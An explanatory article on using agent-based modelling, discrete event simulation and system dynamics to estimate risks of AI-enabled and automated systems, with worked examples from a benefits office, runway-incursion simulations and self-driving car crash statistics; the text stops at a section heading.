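# Agent-based modelling, discrete event simulation and system dynamics for exploring the risks of AI-enabled systems

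## How the three simulation methods work

An agent-based model (ABM) simulates individual actors that follow rules and affect one another, and the system's overall behaviour results from their actions. A discrete event simulation (DES) jumps from one event to the next, usually arrivals, waits and completions in a process with limited staff or equipment. System dynamics (SD) simulates accumulated quantities, their rates of change and the feedback between them. Planners have long used these methods to model hospitals, factories and epidemics. Researchers now also use them to study AI systems within socio-technical systems, where people, organisations and machines together determine the outcome.

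### What event trees and component tests leave out

Safety engineers often use event trees, branching diagrams in which they multiply the probabilities of successive events to calculate the probability of an accident. For example, suppose an AI system decides claims for a welfare benefit and refers the uncertain ones to staff. If the software misreads one claim in ten, and staff who check its work miss one misreading in ten, multiplying the two figures gives a wrong decision on one claim in a hundred.

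That calculation is right as long as both figures stay constant, but the second probably will not, because staff miss more when a backlog hurries them. The backlog grows when the software refers more claims and when wrong decisions come back as appeals. An analyst can add a branch for "staff overloaded" with a higher miss rate, but cannot calculate the probability of overload from the tree, because its branches run only from cause to consequence and never lead back to an earlier fork.

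Testing the parts separately has the same problem. The British magazine Big Issue reported on a tool that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their ability to work. The tool matches the health conditions an applicant enters to the closest entry on a central list, and a human agent then reviews the case and makes the final decision. Its predictions are reportedly correct 87% of the time, and the department says the tool has processed more than 780,000 cases since July 2020. If that rate held throughout, about 100,000 cases reached an agent with a wrong match. How many of those caused harm depends on how much time and attention the agents had, which no test of the matching software can measure.

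This difficulty is generally called emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a whole system that cannot be inferred from any single part. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) start from Herbert Simon's 1962 definition of a complex system as "a large number of parts that interact in a non-simple way", and argue that AI systems and their surroundings fit it. One of their examples is software that predicts house prices. Its predictions influence what people pay, and those prices feed into the next predictions. They add that severe harm can occur without a defect in an AI system, because commercial incentives can push companies to deploy a system in a high-stakes setting without enough safeguards. Much of their case rests on analogy with power grids, pandemics and financial markets. These analogies give good reason to look for feedback, but estimating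 the strength of a particular loop requires a quantitative model.

### Discrete event simulation: a clock and a list

DES grew out of early simulators of queues, and Brailsford, Eldabi and colleagues (2018), in *Hybrid simulation modelling in operational research*, put its age as an established method at well over sixty years. (Operational research is the mathematical study of how organisations run their work.)

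The parts are few. Entities, here the referred claims, move through activities. Resources, here the staff, carry out the activities, and entities wait in a queue when no resource is free. The program also keeps a clock and a list of events due to happen, each with a time attached. It then repeats one loop:

1. Take the earliest event off the list and move the clock to its time.
2. Change the state of the system accordingly: lengthen the queue, free a member of staff, and so on.
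3. Add to the list whatever events now follow, with random durations where the real process varies.
4. Record waits and queue lengths, and go back to the first step until the run ends.

Nothing changes between events, so the program has nothing to compute between them. The clock usually jumps from one event to the next rather than advancing in equal steps, according to the survey *Operational Research* (2023). Here is the start of a run with one official, in which the random draws gave cases A, B and C handling times of 90, 60 and 30 seconds.

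| Clock | Event | Cases waiting | Events left on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | A arrives, work on it starts | 0 | B arrives 9:00:50, A closes 9:01:30 |
| 9:00:50 | B arrives and waits | 1 | C arrives 9:01:10, A closes 9:01:30 |
| 9:01:10 | C arrives and waits | 2 | A closes 9:01:30, D arrives 9:04:00 |
| 9:01:30 | A closes, work on B starts | 1 | B closes 9:02:30, D arrives 9:04:00 |
| 9:02:30 | B closes, work on C starts | 0 | C closes 9:03:00, D arrives 9:04:00 |
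| 9:03:00 | C closes | 0 | D arrives 9:04:00 |

The clock now skips a minute, to the arrival of case D. Case C needed 30 seconds of work but spent 110 seconds in the office, because three cases happened to arrive close together. The official then had nothing to do for a minute, but that free time came too late to shorten C's wait.

The same effect governs the full-sized office. Suppose the staff together close 60 cases an hour when they have work, and treat them as a single server. If cases arrive independently of one another and handling times vary randomly (exponentially, in the standard textbook version), the mean time a case spends in the system, waiting included, is

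mean time in hours = 1 / (60 − arrivals per hour)

At 48 arrivals an hour, this gives 1/12 of an hour, or 5 minutes. At 57 it gives 1/3 of an hour, or 20 minutes, so a 19% increase in arrivals quadruples the time. At 48 arrivals an hour, the staff are idle a fifth of the time, and this spare capacity lets them clear the backlog when arrivals cluster by chance. At 57 they are idle only a twentieth of the time. At 60 they have no spare capacity, and the queue has no stable length.

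The formula holds only under those assumptions. An office with shifts, sick leave, several teams or a rule that urgent cases go first will usually need a simulation, and the modeller can add each of these by changing what happens at an event. The formula is still useful for checking the program, because a correct simulation run under the simple assumptions should give about 5 minutes.

A single run shows only one possible day, because different random draws would produce a different one. Analysts therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with random inputs to estimate how often each outcome occurs. If 30 of 1,000 simulated days contain a wait of more than two hours, the estimate is 3%, with a standard error of roughly half a percentage point. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. An outcome with a probability of one in a million would most likely not occur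 in those 1,000 days. To estimate its probability, analysts use rare-event simulation, which makes the outcome more frequent in the model and then corrects the estimate for that change. More runs reduce only the error from random draws, so a million runs of a model with the wrong causes in it will give a very precise but wrong estimate.

### System dynamics: stocks, flows and loops

Jay Forrester founded SD in the 1950s to understand industrial problems. Its models contain stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, such as a backlog of cases, and flows, which are the rates that fill or drain them. Naugle, Langarudi and Clancy (2023), in *What is System Dynamics Modeling?*, add constants, and auxiliaries, which vary but do not accumulate. They consider the method distinctive for its use of feedback, a chain of causes that leads back to where it began. Reinforcing feedback amplifies a change,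 and balancing feedback counteracts it. They point out that every feedback loop must contain at least one stock, because otherwise a variable would have to hold two values at the same moment.

SD treats time as continuous, but a computer advances it in small steps, with what mathematicians call difference equations. For the benefits office the equation is

backlog next = backlog now + step length × (new cases + returning cases − closed cases)

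At each step, the program calculates all the flows from the current stocks, updates every stock and moves the clock forward. The calculations usually include no random variation.

The queue model above ignored closed cases that return as appeals. If 48 new cases arrive each hour, staff close 60 and 10% of those return, the inflow is 48 + 6 = 54 and the backlog falls by 6 an hour. A large backlog might make staff hurry. If they close 72 cases an hour but make worse decisions, so that 40% come back, the inflow is 48 + 28.8 = 76.8 and the backlog grows by 4.8 an hour. Staff then close more cases but permanently resolve only 43.2 an hour (60% of 72), down from 54 (90% of 60).

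If the hurrying starts at a backlog of 100, a surge that leaves the office with 90 cases clears in 15 working hours, but one that leaves it with 120 causes a permanent overload. In the second case, the backlog after 40 hours is 312 and still rising, long after arrivals have gone back to normal.

In those figures, appeals come back at once, but real appeals take time. The delay makes the trap harder to fall into but also harder to notice. When staff first speed up, they still receive only 6 appeals an hour, from their earlier, more careful decisions, so the backlog drops by 18 an hour (48 + 6 − 72). A manager would conclude that hurrying works. If the backlog falls below 100 before appeals against the hurried decisions arrive, staff slow down and the office may well escape the trap. Otherwise, the backlog starts growing by 4.8 an hour. With a fixed delay of 40 working hours, this happens whenever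 the backlog starts more than 720 cases above the threshold (18 × 40).

The toy numbers have a proper theory behind them. Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar (2014), in *When to Use Speedup*, analysed services in which faster work raises the chance of a return, with intensive care units among their motivating cases. Their central quantity is the number of servers that the work requires:

required servers = arrivals / ((1 − share returning) × cases one server closes per hour)

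Speeding up relieves the system if this number falls and harms it if the number rises. In the benefits office, with the whole staff counted as one server, the number is 0.89 at the normal pace and 1.11 when staff hurry. The staff can keep up with the work at 0.89 but not at 1.11, so once hurrying takes hold, the backlog grows without limit.

Chan and colleagues also found a less obvious case. If the staff can just about cope even with the hurried workload, the system has two resting points, and chance can move it between them. In one simulation, about 24 people needed service at the lower resting point and about 40 at the upper one. The system stayed near the lower one for about 220 days, long enough to look stable, and then shifted to the upper one with no change in the rules or the average demand. A burst of arrivals is enough to cause such a shift.

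In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) built an SD model of the same kind of tipping in crews under acute pressure, drawing on accounts of disasters such as the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. The model's stock is the number of unresolved interruptions. As it grows, so does stress, which at first makes people work faster (balancing feedback) but eventually makes them worse at the job (reinforcing feedback). The simulated crew coped when interruptions arrived 100% faster for one minute, but when the increase was 120%, performance recovered briefly and then collapsed permanently.

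Those percentages are not very reliable because they depend on the Yerkes-Dodson curve, an inverted U between stress and performance that goes back to experiments with mice and electric shocks. Critics dispute how far the curve generalises, though Rudolph and Repenning defend it for urgent tasks. The existence of a tipping point is much more certain than its location, because any curve on which performance first exceeds the rate of new demands, and then drops below it as work piles up, will produce one.

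Several parts of the hurrying loop have appeared at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reported in August that the number of pending "higher-level reviews", in which a claim gets a second look before it goes to the appeals board, had doubled since President Trump took office. One veteran received a denial citing medical issues unrelated to his situation. In November, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported employees' complaints that a tool meant to speed up claims review makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Officials insist that AI will not replace human claims processors (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

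The loop would produce this pattern, but so would a department that decided many more claims at an unchanged error rate, because more decisions bring more requests for review. Comparing the share of decisions that come back for review before and after the push for speed would distinguish the two explanations, and the model requires that same share.

### Agent-based models: individuals and their contacts

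ABMs have their roots in social science. An early example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of residential segregation, which he worked out on a real chequerboard. A modeller specifies agents with their own characteristics, rules for what each agent does, a network or space that determines who can affect whom, and the order in which agents act. At each step, each agent in turn observes its surroundings and applies its rules, and the program then records the new state of the whole population.

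The order in which agents act can change how fast a behaviour spreads, even when their rules stay the same. Imagine a row of applicants who each copy phrases from the neighbour to their left. If they all act at once on what they observed in the previous step, a new phrase moves one place per step. If they act one after another from left to right, it can spread along the entire row in a single step. A careful modeller therefore tries more than one order.

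*A mathematical formalism for agent-based modeling* (2008) also describes two common ways of handling time in an ABM, with an event list or with a clock that advances in equal steps. *Agent-based Computational Economics in Management Accounting Research* (2020) classes ABMs as a kind of DES in which the agents' own actions are the main trigger of change. In practice, DES and ABM differ mostly in whether the modeller chooses to describe a process or a population.

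In the benefits office, suppose the agents are applicants, and some learn a wording that gets a claim referred to a human. They would rather have a person look at their case, so they use the wording and pass it on. Whether it keeps spreading depends on how many others each copier recruits on average. If a copier shows the wording to ten applicants and each has an 8% chance of adopting it, the average is 0.8. A chain that starts with one person then reaches an average of five people, including the first, before it dies out. If the chance is 12%, the average is 1.2, and each round of copying is on average 20% larger than the last. In the twentieth round, a chain that started with one person adds about 38 new copiers on average. Referrals surge until few applicants are left who have not seen the wording.

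Individual chains vary widely around that average. Even at 1.2, about two chains in three die out by chance, most of them early, and the rest grow far beyond 38. A modeller who ran the program once or twice could easily conclude that the wording poses no problem. The average number of recruits per person has to be calculated over those who copy the wording, rather than all applicants, because well-connected people are both more likely to pick it up and able to pass it to more applicants. A single benefits adviser or online forum can therefore start a surge in a population where the typical applicant would recruit fewer than one other.

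The surge is emergent in the strict sense because no applicant's rule includes it and the software handles each claim as it did before. A test on last year's claims would reveal no problem, since those claims do not contain the wording.

SD can also represent the copying, by treating it as an epidemic. *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) sets out the standard epidemic model in SD form, with three stocks (susceptible, infected and recovered people), two flows between them and three feedback loops. The same model can be used with copying in place of infection. It reproduces the threshold at one recruit per copier, but it treats everyone in a stock as alike, so it averages out both the adviser with hundreds of clients and the chains of copying that die out by chance.

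Naugle and colleagues argue that averaging of this kind does not define SD, though some would say it does. In their view, the field worked with aggregates partly because early computers were weak, and nothing in the method's definition prevents a modeller from splitting a stock into many. The translation also works in the other direction, as *Design and Analysis* cites a result by Macal that every well-formed SD model has an equivalent ABM. This generality makes ABMs harder to analyse, and *A mathematical formalism for agent-based modeling* noted that few mathematical tools existed for doing so. Chan and colleagues could prove where their system tips, but someone with an ABM generally has to run it many times and observe the results.

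### Joining the methods

Comparing the three versions of the office shows what each leaves out. The queue model handles chance correctly but draws the system's boundary too narrowly, because it omits the 10% of cases that return. At 57 new arrivals an hour, it gives a mean time of 20 minutes. With returns included, 63 cases come in each hour and only 60 are closed, so the backlog grows by 3 an hour and never reaches a steady state. Even at 48 new arrivals an hour, returns raise total arrivals to 53.3 an hour and the mean time per visit from 5 minutes to 9.

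SD has the opposite flaw. If both models leave out appeals, then with 57 arrivals and 60 closures the SD backlog falls to zero and stays there, because SD uses average rates. It therefore misses the 20-minute wait, which comes entirely from cases that happen to arrive together. Both models also take the number of new cases as given. Only the ABM can be used to explore why that number might rise from 48 to 57, but an ABM of applicants alone contains no staff, so it can't show how the rise affects waiting times.

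Hybrid simulation combines two or more of the methods. In the benefits office, an ABM of applicants could generate the claims, a DES could move each claim through the queue, and an SD model could track staff fatigue and the number of decisions that will come back as appeals. *Managing Shared Hospital Capacity for Medical Tourism* (2026) sensibly recommends adding agents to a queue model when patients' own decisions change the demand on a resource. Shoaib, Tako and Rahimifard (2026), in *A Hybrid Discrete-Event and Agent-Based Simulation Approach to Model Circular Supply Chains*, used a similar combination to study reusable surgical scissors. They treated the members of the supply chain as agents and simulated cleaning, repair and reassembly as processes with queues, because an operation may not go ahead if an instrument is missing.

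How the pieces connect matters as much as which pieces a modeller picks. Brailsford and colleagues adopt a classification with four kinds of link:

- *Sequential*: one model runs to the end and hands its output to the next, once.
- *Enriching*: one method dominates and borrows elements of another.
- *Interaction*: separate models of equal importance exchange results repeatedly while they run.
- *Integration*: a single model in which nobody can tell where one method stops and the other begins.

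A sequential link would fail in the benefits office. If long waits send more applicants to online forums for advice, and the forums spread the wording, then the queue and the copying affect each other. The linked models have to exchange information in both directions during the run, or they will leave out the harmful feedback loop.

A hybrid is not always better, because each added part brings its own assumptions and each link between parts can also be wrong. Suppose copying lifts new cases to 57 an hour, the backlog passes the threshold and staff begin to hurry. Once the hurried decisions start to return, the backlog in the combined model grows by 13.8 cases an hour (57 + 28.8 − 72). That figure depends on guesses about how people copy, how staff respond to pressure and how often applicants appeal, so an error in any of them affects the result. Validation means testing whether a model represents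 the real system well enough for a stated use, and Brailsford and colleagues list new methods for it among the things hybrid simulation still needs.

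## Simulating runway collisions

The benefits office was a toy example, but ABM is well established in air traffic safety analysis. For more than twenty years, analysts at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR have used agent-based simulations of airport operations to estimate the probability of a collision. Much of their work concerns runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway's protected area when it should not be. In January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus collided with a coast guard aircraft at Tokyo's Haneda airport. All 379 people on the airliner escaped, but five of the six on the coast guard aircraft died. Such accidents are so rare that their likelihood is hard to estimate, as Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* noted afterwards.

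The alarms in NLR's models are conventional automation. They go off when measured positions cross preset distances, and they don't learn from data. But they raise a question that also applies to AI systems, which is how much an automatic safeguard helps when the people around it are also watching.

### Agents with false beliefs

In NLR's main example, aircraft have to taxi across a runway that others use for take-off. *Safety Risk Assessment by Monte Carlo Simulation of Complex Safety Critical Operations* (Blom, Stroeve and de Jong, 2006) describes the normal procedure. If no aircraft is about to take off, the runway controller clears the taxiing aircraft to cross and switches off the stop bar, a row of red lights across the taxiway. The crew confirms, crosses and reports that it has left the runway. The controller has two alarms, one for an aircraft that passes a lit stop bar and one for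 a runway incursion.

*Human performance modelling for accident risk assessment of active runway crossing operation* (Stroeve and Blom, 2005) simulates an aircraft that crosses a runway while another is taking off from it. The agents include the two aircraft, the pilot flying each one, the runway controller and the technical systems. Each agent has its own information about where the others are and what they intend, and that information can be wrong. For example, the taxiing pilot may think the aircraft is on an ordinary taxiway when it is about to enter the runway, or may know that the runway is ahead but wrongly think that the controller has allowed the crossing.

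These beliefs determine what the agents do. A pilot who expects a runway watches for traffic more carefully than one who expects a taxiway. A taxiing pilot who notices a conflict stops unless the aircraft is already too close to the centre of the runway, while the pilot of a departing aircraft brakes if there is room to stop. A controller who notices the conflict tells both pilots to hold. Each of these reactions takes time and can fail, since a controller may overlook an alarm and a pilot may miss a radio call. Simulated pilots can also switch to working faster but making more errors, much like the hurried staff in the benefits office.

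Blom, Stroeve and Bosse (2013), in *Modelling of potential hazards in agent-based safety risk analysis*, compare the way errors travel between agents to Chinese whispers, the game in which a sentence changes as it is whispered from person to person. Suppose a crew correctly reads back an instruction to stop short of the runway and then takes a wrong turn. The controller, having heard the correct readback, expects the crew to stop, and a pilot with a valid take-off clearance expects the runway to be empty. All three are now acting on false beliefs, although only the taxiing crew has made a mistake.

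### Petri nets

An ordinary Petri net is a diagram of circles, called places, and rectangles, called transitions, with arrows between them. Tokens in the places mark the current state. When a transition fires, it removes tokens from the places that lead into it and puts tokens in the places it leads to. An alarm could have two places, "silent" and "sounding", and one token that moves between them.

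Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom of NLR extended these nets in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions. As the research lab Ink & Switch explains, tokens in the extended version carry data, such as an aircraft's position and speed. While a token stays where it is, its data change continuously, following equations that can include random noise. A transition can depend on the data and can wait a random time before it fires. The aircraft therefore keep moving between events, such as glances out of the cockpit window, whereas nothing changes between events in an ordinary DES.

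Each agent has its own small nets. *Safety assessment of a future taxi into position and hold operation* (Stroeve, van Doorn and Bakker, 2013) uses 23 nets for eight agents. It models a planned procedure for lining up on a runway that other aircraft use for landing, and simulates a crew that lines up too early. One net tracks the landing aircraft. When the radar places the landing aircraft close enough to the runway and the aircraft lining up close enough to the runway's centre line, a transition in a second net turns on the alert. The alert changes what the pilots believe, and they brake or break off the landing. A collision happens in a run if nobody reacts in time and the aircraft meet.

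### Splitting the risk into conditional parts

For a crossing 1,000 metres along the runway in good visibility, Stroeve and Blom put the total collision risk at about 7 in a billion take-offs. A program that simulated ordinary take-offs would have to run about 140 million of them, on average, to produce one collision. NLR therefore splits the risk by the situation in which the conflict starts:

collision risk = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × probability of a collision in that situation)

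The second factor is the conditional collision risk, and the program can estimate it by starting every run with the situation already in place.

| What the taxiing pilot believes | Probability per take-off | Conditional collision risk | Collision risk per take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is an ordinary taxiway" | 3.5 in 100,000 | 1.7 in 10,000 | 6.0 in a billion |
| "I am allowed to cross the runway" | 20 in 100,000 | 0.055 in 10,000 | 1.1 in a billion |

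A lost pilot now causes a collision about once in 6,000 runs, so 600,000 runs yield about 100 collisions, enough for a standard error of about 10%. (Estimates for self-driving cars often use other techniques, which make crashes more likely within the simulation itself.) The split also shows that lost pilots account for more than four-fifths of the risk. Pilots who wrongly think they may cross are almost six times as common, but lost pilots are about 30 times as likely to collide once the conflict has begun.

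The simulation estimates only the conditional risk, so Stroeve and Blom had to supply the probability of each situation as an input. Any error in that probability changes the situation's estimated risk by the same factor. If pilots get lost twice as often as Stroeve and Blom assumed, the 6.0 becomes 12.

### What an alarm is worth

Stroeve and Blom then reran the case of the lost pilot with different people watching for conflicts, both with the alarms on and with them off. The figures are collisions per 10,000 such cases.

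| Who is watching | Alarms on | Alarms off |
|---|---|---|
| Both pilots and the controller | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Everyone except the pilot taking off | 4.0 | 17 |
| Everyone except the controller | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Everyone except the taxiing pilot | 94 | 110 |

With nobody watching, the figure is 890, and only lucky timing prevents a collision in the other cases.

The alarms hardly reduce the risk of a collision when everyone is watching. They sound in the control tower, where the controller has to notice them, understand the situation and radio the pilots. In good visibility, the pilots have usually seen each other and reacted by then. If the pilot taking off is not watching, the alarms cut the risk about fourfold, because the controller's call can make up for the pilot's inattention. The alarms have no effect when the controller is not watching, because nobody passes the warning on.

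An alarm's benefit at a particular airport therefore depends on how often people there fail to watch. The alarm prevents 0.5 collisions per 10,000 cases when everyone is watching and 13 when the pilot taking off is not. If that pilot fails to watch in more than about one case in 27, those cases provide most of the alarm's benefit. A trial with attentive crews would make the alarm look almost useless. Stroeve and Blom give no error margins, so small differences in the table, such as 1.7 against 2.2, are less reliable than large ones.

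Before the simulation, pilots and controllers estimated how well they could prevent such a collision, and their estimate of the tower controller's contribution was higher than the model's result. Evidence from real conflicts supports the model's result. *Preventing Runway Conflicts*, a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, found that about 80% of high-hazard runway conflicts occurred in good visibility, and that a large proportion developed too quickly for the tower to intervene. Sammut and Zammit Mangion, in *Runway Conflict Alerting During Take-off and Landing*, point out that an alarm cannot flag an aircraft coming from a taxiway until it crosses the hold line, where it should have stopped, which leaves very little time to respond.

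### Comparison with event trees

In the usual event tree, the analyst treats the safeguards as independent. With everyone watching, the alarms multiply the risk by 0.77 (1.7 / 2.2). If the safeguards were independent, the same factor would apply when the pilot taking off is not watching. The alarms would then reduce the risk from 17 to about 13, but in the simulation they reduce it to 4.

An analyst could correct the tree by giving the alarms a different failure probability on each branch, but would first have to find those probabilities. Stroeve, Som and colleagues (2016), in *Strengthening air traffic safety management by moving from outcome-based towards risk-based evaluation*, note that such probabilities usually come from expert judgement because other data are lacking. An ABM also needs expert judgement, but on questions that are easier to answer. A pilot can say roughly how often crews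 look outside while taxiing, but would struggle to say how often a controller's call would prevent a collision that both pilots had failed to avoid.

*Contrasting safety assessments of a runway incursion scenario* (Stroeve, Blom and Bakker, 2013) assessed a single incursion scenario with both methods. The two assessments led to considerably different conclusions about how people and technical systems affect the accident risk. In the ABM, the risk emerged from all their interactions together. The choice of method can therefore change the conclusions, but there are too few accidents to determine which conclusions are right. The researchers had also helped to develop one of the two methods.

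Event trees also have practical advantages. Blom, Stroeve and Bosse concede that NLR's approach requires considerable expertise in modelling and rare-event simulation. *An object oriented approach to risk and reliability analysis methodology* (2004), from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, describes a compromise. The method builds the branching probabilities into simulated objects, for cases where an analyst cannot work out the order of events beforehand. Sandia's researchers tried it on runway incursions.

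### One radar error, three failures

In the planned line-up procedure, the alert goes directly to both cockpits. With all the equipment working, about 3 in a million simulated conflicts ended in a collision. With the alert system out of order, about 2 in 100 did, some 7,000 times as many. Sending the alert to the pilots saves the time the controller would need, but the line-up study also differs from the 2005 model in other ways. It includes poor visibility, in which pilots depend far more on the equipment, and it leaves out the runway controller. Its simulated pilots also act on every alert they notice, whereas real crews who had experienced many false alarms might hesitate.

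The study also found a serious weakness in the system, which relies on radar that sometimes shows aircraft in the wrong place. If the radar wrongly shows that the landing aircraft has passed the waiting one, the system automatically switches off the stop bar, and the waiting crew takes this as permission to line up. The incursion alert does not go off because it depends on the same radar data, and the waiting crew's cockpit display also shows the landing aircraft in the wrong position. Such errors caused a little over a third of the simulated conflicts but about 99% of the collision risk.

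An analyst who treated the stop bar, the alert and the display as independent would have counted this single fault as three separate, unlikely faults. Proposals at a workshop on remedies included running the stop bar and the alert on separate data sources, and having crews leave their checklists until they have finished lining up, so that they keep looking out. Of the NLR runway studies described here, this one comes closest to newer automation, although its alert is still a fixed rule about two distances.

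### Near misses and luck

The US Federal Aviation Administration grades runway incursions from A, in which the aircraft narrowly avoided a collision, to D, which had no immediate safety consequences. Stroeve, Som and colleagues found that the grade depends mainly on how close the aircraft came to each other, which is partly a matter of luck. They used an ABM to estimate how likely a collision had been when each of several real incursions began.

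In an incursion graded A, a small aircraft entered a runway without clearance, and a landing Cessna passed about 15 metres above its nose. The simulated collision risk was 3 in 100,000. In one graded D, a pilot took a wrong turn and taxied onto a runway, and the landing aircraft broke off its approach one mile away. The simulated risk was 2.4 in 1,000, or 80 times as high. The second pilot was lost, whereas the first knew that the aircraft was entering a runway and had reason to look for traffic.

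Those two incursions also happened at different points along the runway. A third, graded C, matches the one graded D in location, visibility and aircraft size, but its pilot lined up deliberately, wrongly thinking this was allowed, while the pilot in the one graded D was lost. Its collision risk was 6.6 in a million, so being lost made a collision about 360 times as likely.

This result comes partly from the analysts' assumption that lost pilots keep a poorer lookout. The simulation estimates how large the effect is and when it matters. In one set of runs, a large aircraft was landing in good visibility and a small one entered near the start of the runway. Moving the hold line from 46 to 122 metres from the centre of the runway cut the risk about 3,000-fold for pilots who knew where they were, but only fivefold for lost ones. The extra distance gives pilots more time to see the other aircraft,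 but this helps little if they aren't looking. In dense fog, knowing where they were no longer helped pilots, and the risk was a few in 100 for both groups.

Incident reports often leave out what the pilot believed. When Stroeve, Som and colleagues matched 232 real incursions to their list of scenarios, 31% fitted more than one, frequently because the report did not explain why the pilot or driver had entered the runway. In those cases they gave each possible scenario equal weight, and they recommended that investigators ask pilots and drivers for their account of what happened.

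### Hazards left out of the model

NLR collects hazards in brainstorming sessions with pilots, controllers and other experts. Nobody may analyse a hazard or suggest a solution during a session, because that could shorten the list. By 2013, the laboratory's database held more than 4,000 entries, which its analysts condensed into 525 distinct hazards. They either build each hazard that matters to an operation into the ABM, or leave it out and estimate separately how much it could change the result. They call the second option bias and uncertainty assessment.

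Building a hazard into the simulation is more informative, because the simulation can then show how it combines with other hazards. Blom, Stroeve and Bosse tried to increase the number of hazards that could be built in. NLR's 13 existing building blocks for agents could not model 30% of the hazards in a random half of the set. After they added 25 more, for things such as trust, surprise and exhaustion, the share fell below 3%. However, they tested this by "mental simulation", in which a team reasoned about whether a building block could represent a hazard, so the result reflects what the team believed it could model. They left integrating the new blocks with the old ones for later research.

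A bias and uncertainty assessment starts with a list of every assumption in the model. Analysts judge how far each one might be from reality, estimate how strongly it affects the collision risk, and combine the effects into a range for that risk. The line-up model has 168 numerical parameters. The analysts judged that 118 hardly mattered and examined the other 50 with more simulations, searches of databases and the literature, and interviews with two pilots and three current or former controllers.

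The pilots disagreed about whether crews keep checking for traffic while lining up. One said that they check very regularly, and the other that they stop looking at the approaching aircraft once they believe it is safe to go. This matters because, in the model, checking frequently instead of once reduces the risk about tenfold. A controller said that false radar positions of some kind occur almost daily, but knew of no case of the dangerous kind.

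The final estimate was 1.7 collisions in 100 million, with a 95% range extending a factor of 79 in each direction. The estimate was about 15 times the safety target, but the bottom of the range was below the target, so Stroeve, van Doorn and Bakker called the risk potentially unacceptable. Their range accounts for uncertainty in the numerical parameters, but they did not systematically assess the other assumptions, such as the absence of a runway controller or the rules for pilots' decisions. The true risk could therefore lie outside the range.

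### What accident records can test

Accident records allow a rough check of the total risk estimate. For ten main types of incursion, Stroeve, Som and colleagues tentatively estimated a combined collision risk of 1.4 in 100 million per take-off or landing. The US had about 1,000 reported incursions a year between 2008 and 2013, at a rate of 2 per 100,000 take-offs and landings, which implies about 50 million take-offs and landings a year. With that much traffic, the estimated risk would produce 0.7 collisions a year. There were eight accidents in the 14 years from 1998 to 2011, or just under 0.6 a year.

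The match is encouraging, but it is weak evidence. Eight accidents are compatible with any true rate from about 0.25 to 1.1 a year, and the ten types leave out other kinds of incursion. Overestimates for one type could cancel out underestimates for another. The full list has 169 main scenarios, many with dozens or hundreds of variants, so most have no accident to compare with. For example, the 360-fold effect of being lost cannot be checked against accident records.

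Incidents are far more common than accidents, and modellers can use them to test the simulated steps that lead to a collision. Stroeve, Som and colleagues suggest comparing the model with records of when pilots and controllers noticed a conflict, what they did next and how the distance between the aircraft changed. If simulated pilots brake two seconds earlier than real ones, a few hundred well-documented incidents could reveal the difference. They would provide less evidence about the rare cases that produce collisions, in which everyone reacts late.

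### From pilots to neural networks

The same extended Petri nets are now part of research on formal safety guarantees for AI. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, aims to build models that represent both a physical system and the AI that controls it, and to state precisely what counts as safe for the two together. Ink & Switch's worked examples are deliveries of liquid gas, maintenance of a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory. Ink & Switch sees the controller as the only difference between the air traffic problem and the programme's, since NLR modelled human operators and procedural automation, whereas Safeguarded AI focuses on neural networks.

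That difference affects how analysts can check a model. NLR described a pilot's lookout with a few quantities, such as the average time between glances, and asked pilots whether the values were plausible. A large neural network has no comparably short description, and there is no equivalent of a pilot to ask. But analysts can put the actual network into the simulation and run it millions of times, which they can't do with a pilot. The results then depend on whether the simulated inputs resemble what the network will receive in use. Likewise, a formal proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the Petri net describes that system correctly.

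## Estimating how often self-driving cars crash

Neural networks already control driverless taxis in ordinary traffic, and unlike the planned runway procedures, these taxis have a long record of real use. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries passengers in several American cities without a driver. Its cars have driven far enough to show how often they are in crashes that injure someone. But deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles give only a rough estimate of the rate, and researchers use simulation to supplement this data.

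### The 3/n rule

Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability p of a death, whatever happened on other miles. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so the largest p still compatible with the record satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Therefore

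highest compatible rate ≈ 3 / n

If a hospital has used a device 300 times without a failure, it can claim with 95% confidence only that the device fails less than once in 100 uses.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to demonstrate a rate no higher. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover the full distance.

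After a death, the fleet must drive farther to support the same claim. The figures below are based on the Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of rare events.

| Deaths so far | Highest compatible rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 / n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 / n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 / n | 711 million |

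All of this assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, pointed this out in a mailing-list discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo pools the miles of all its software and hardware versions, because splitting them would leave too few for each version. The pooled rate is therefore an average over past versions, and a bad update could make the cars more dangerous well before that rate rose noticeably. The rule also treats miles as independent, although a fault shared by a whole fleet could affect many cars at once.

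### What the driverless miles show

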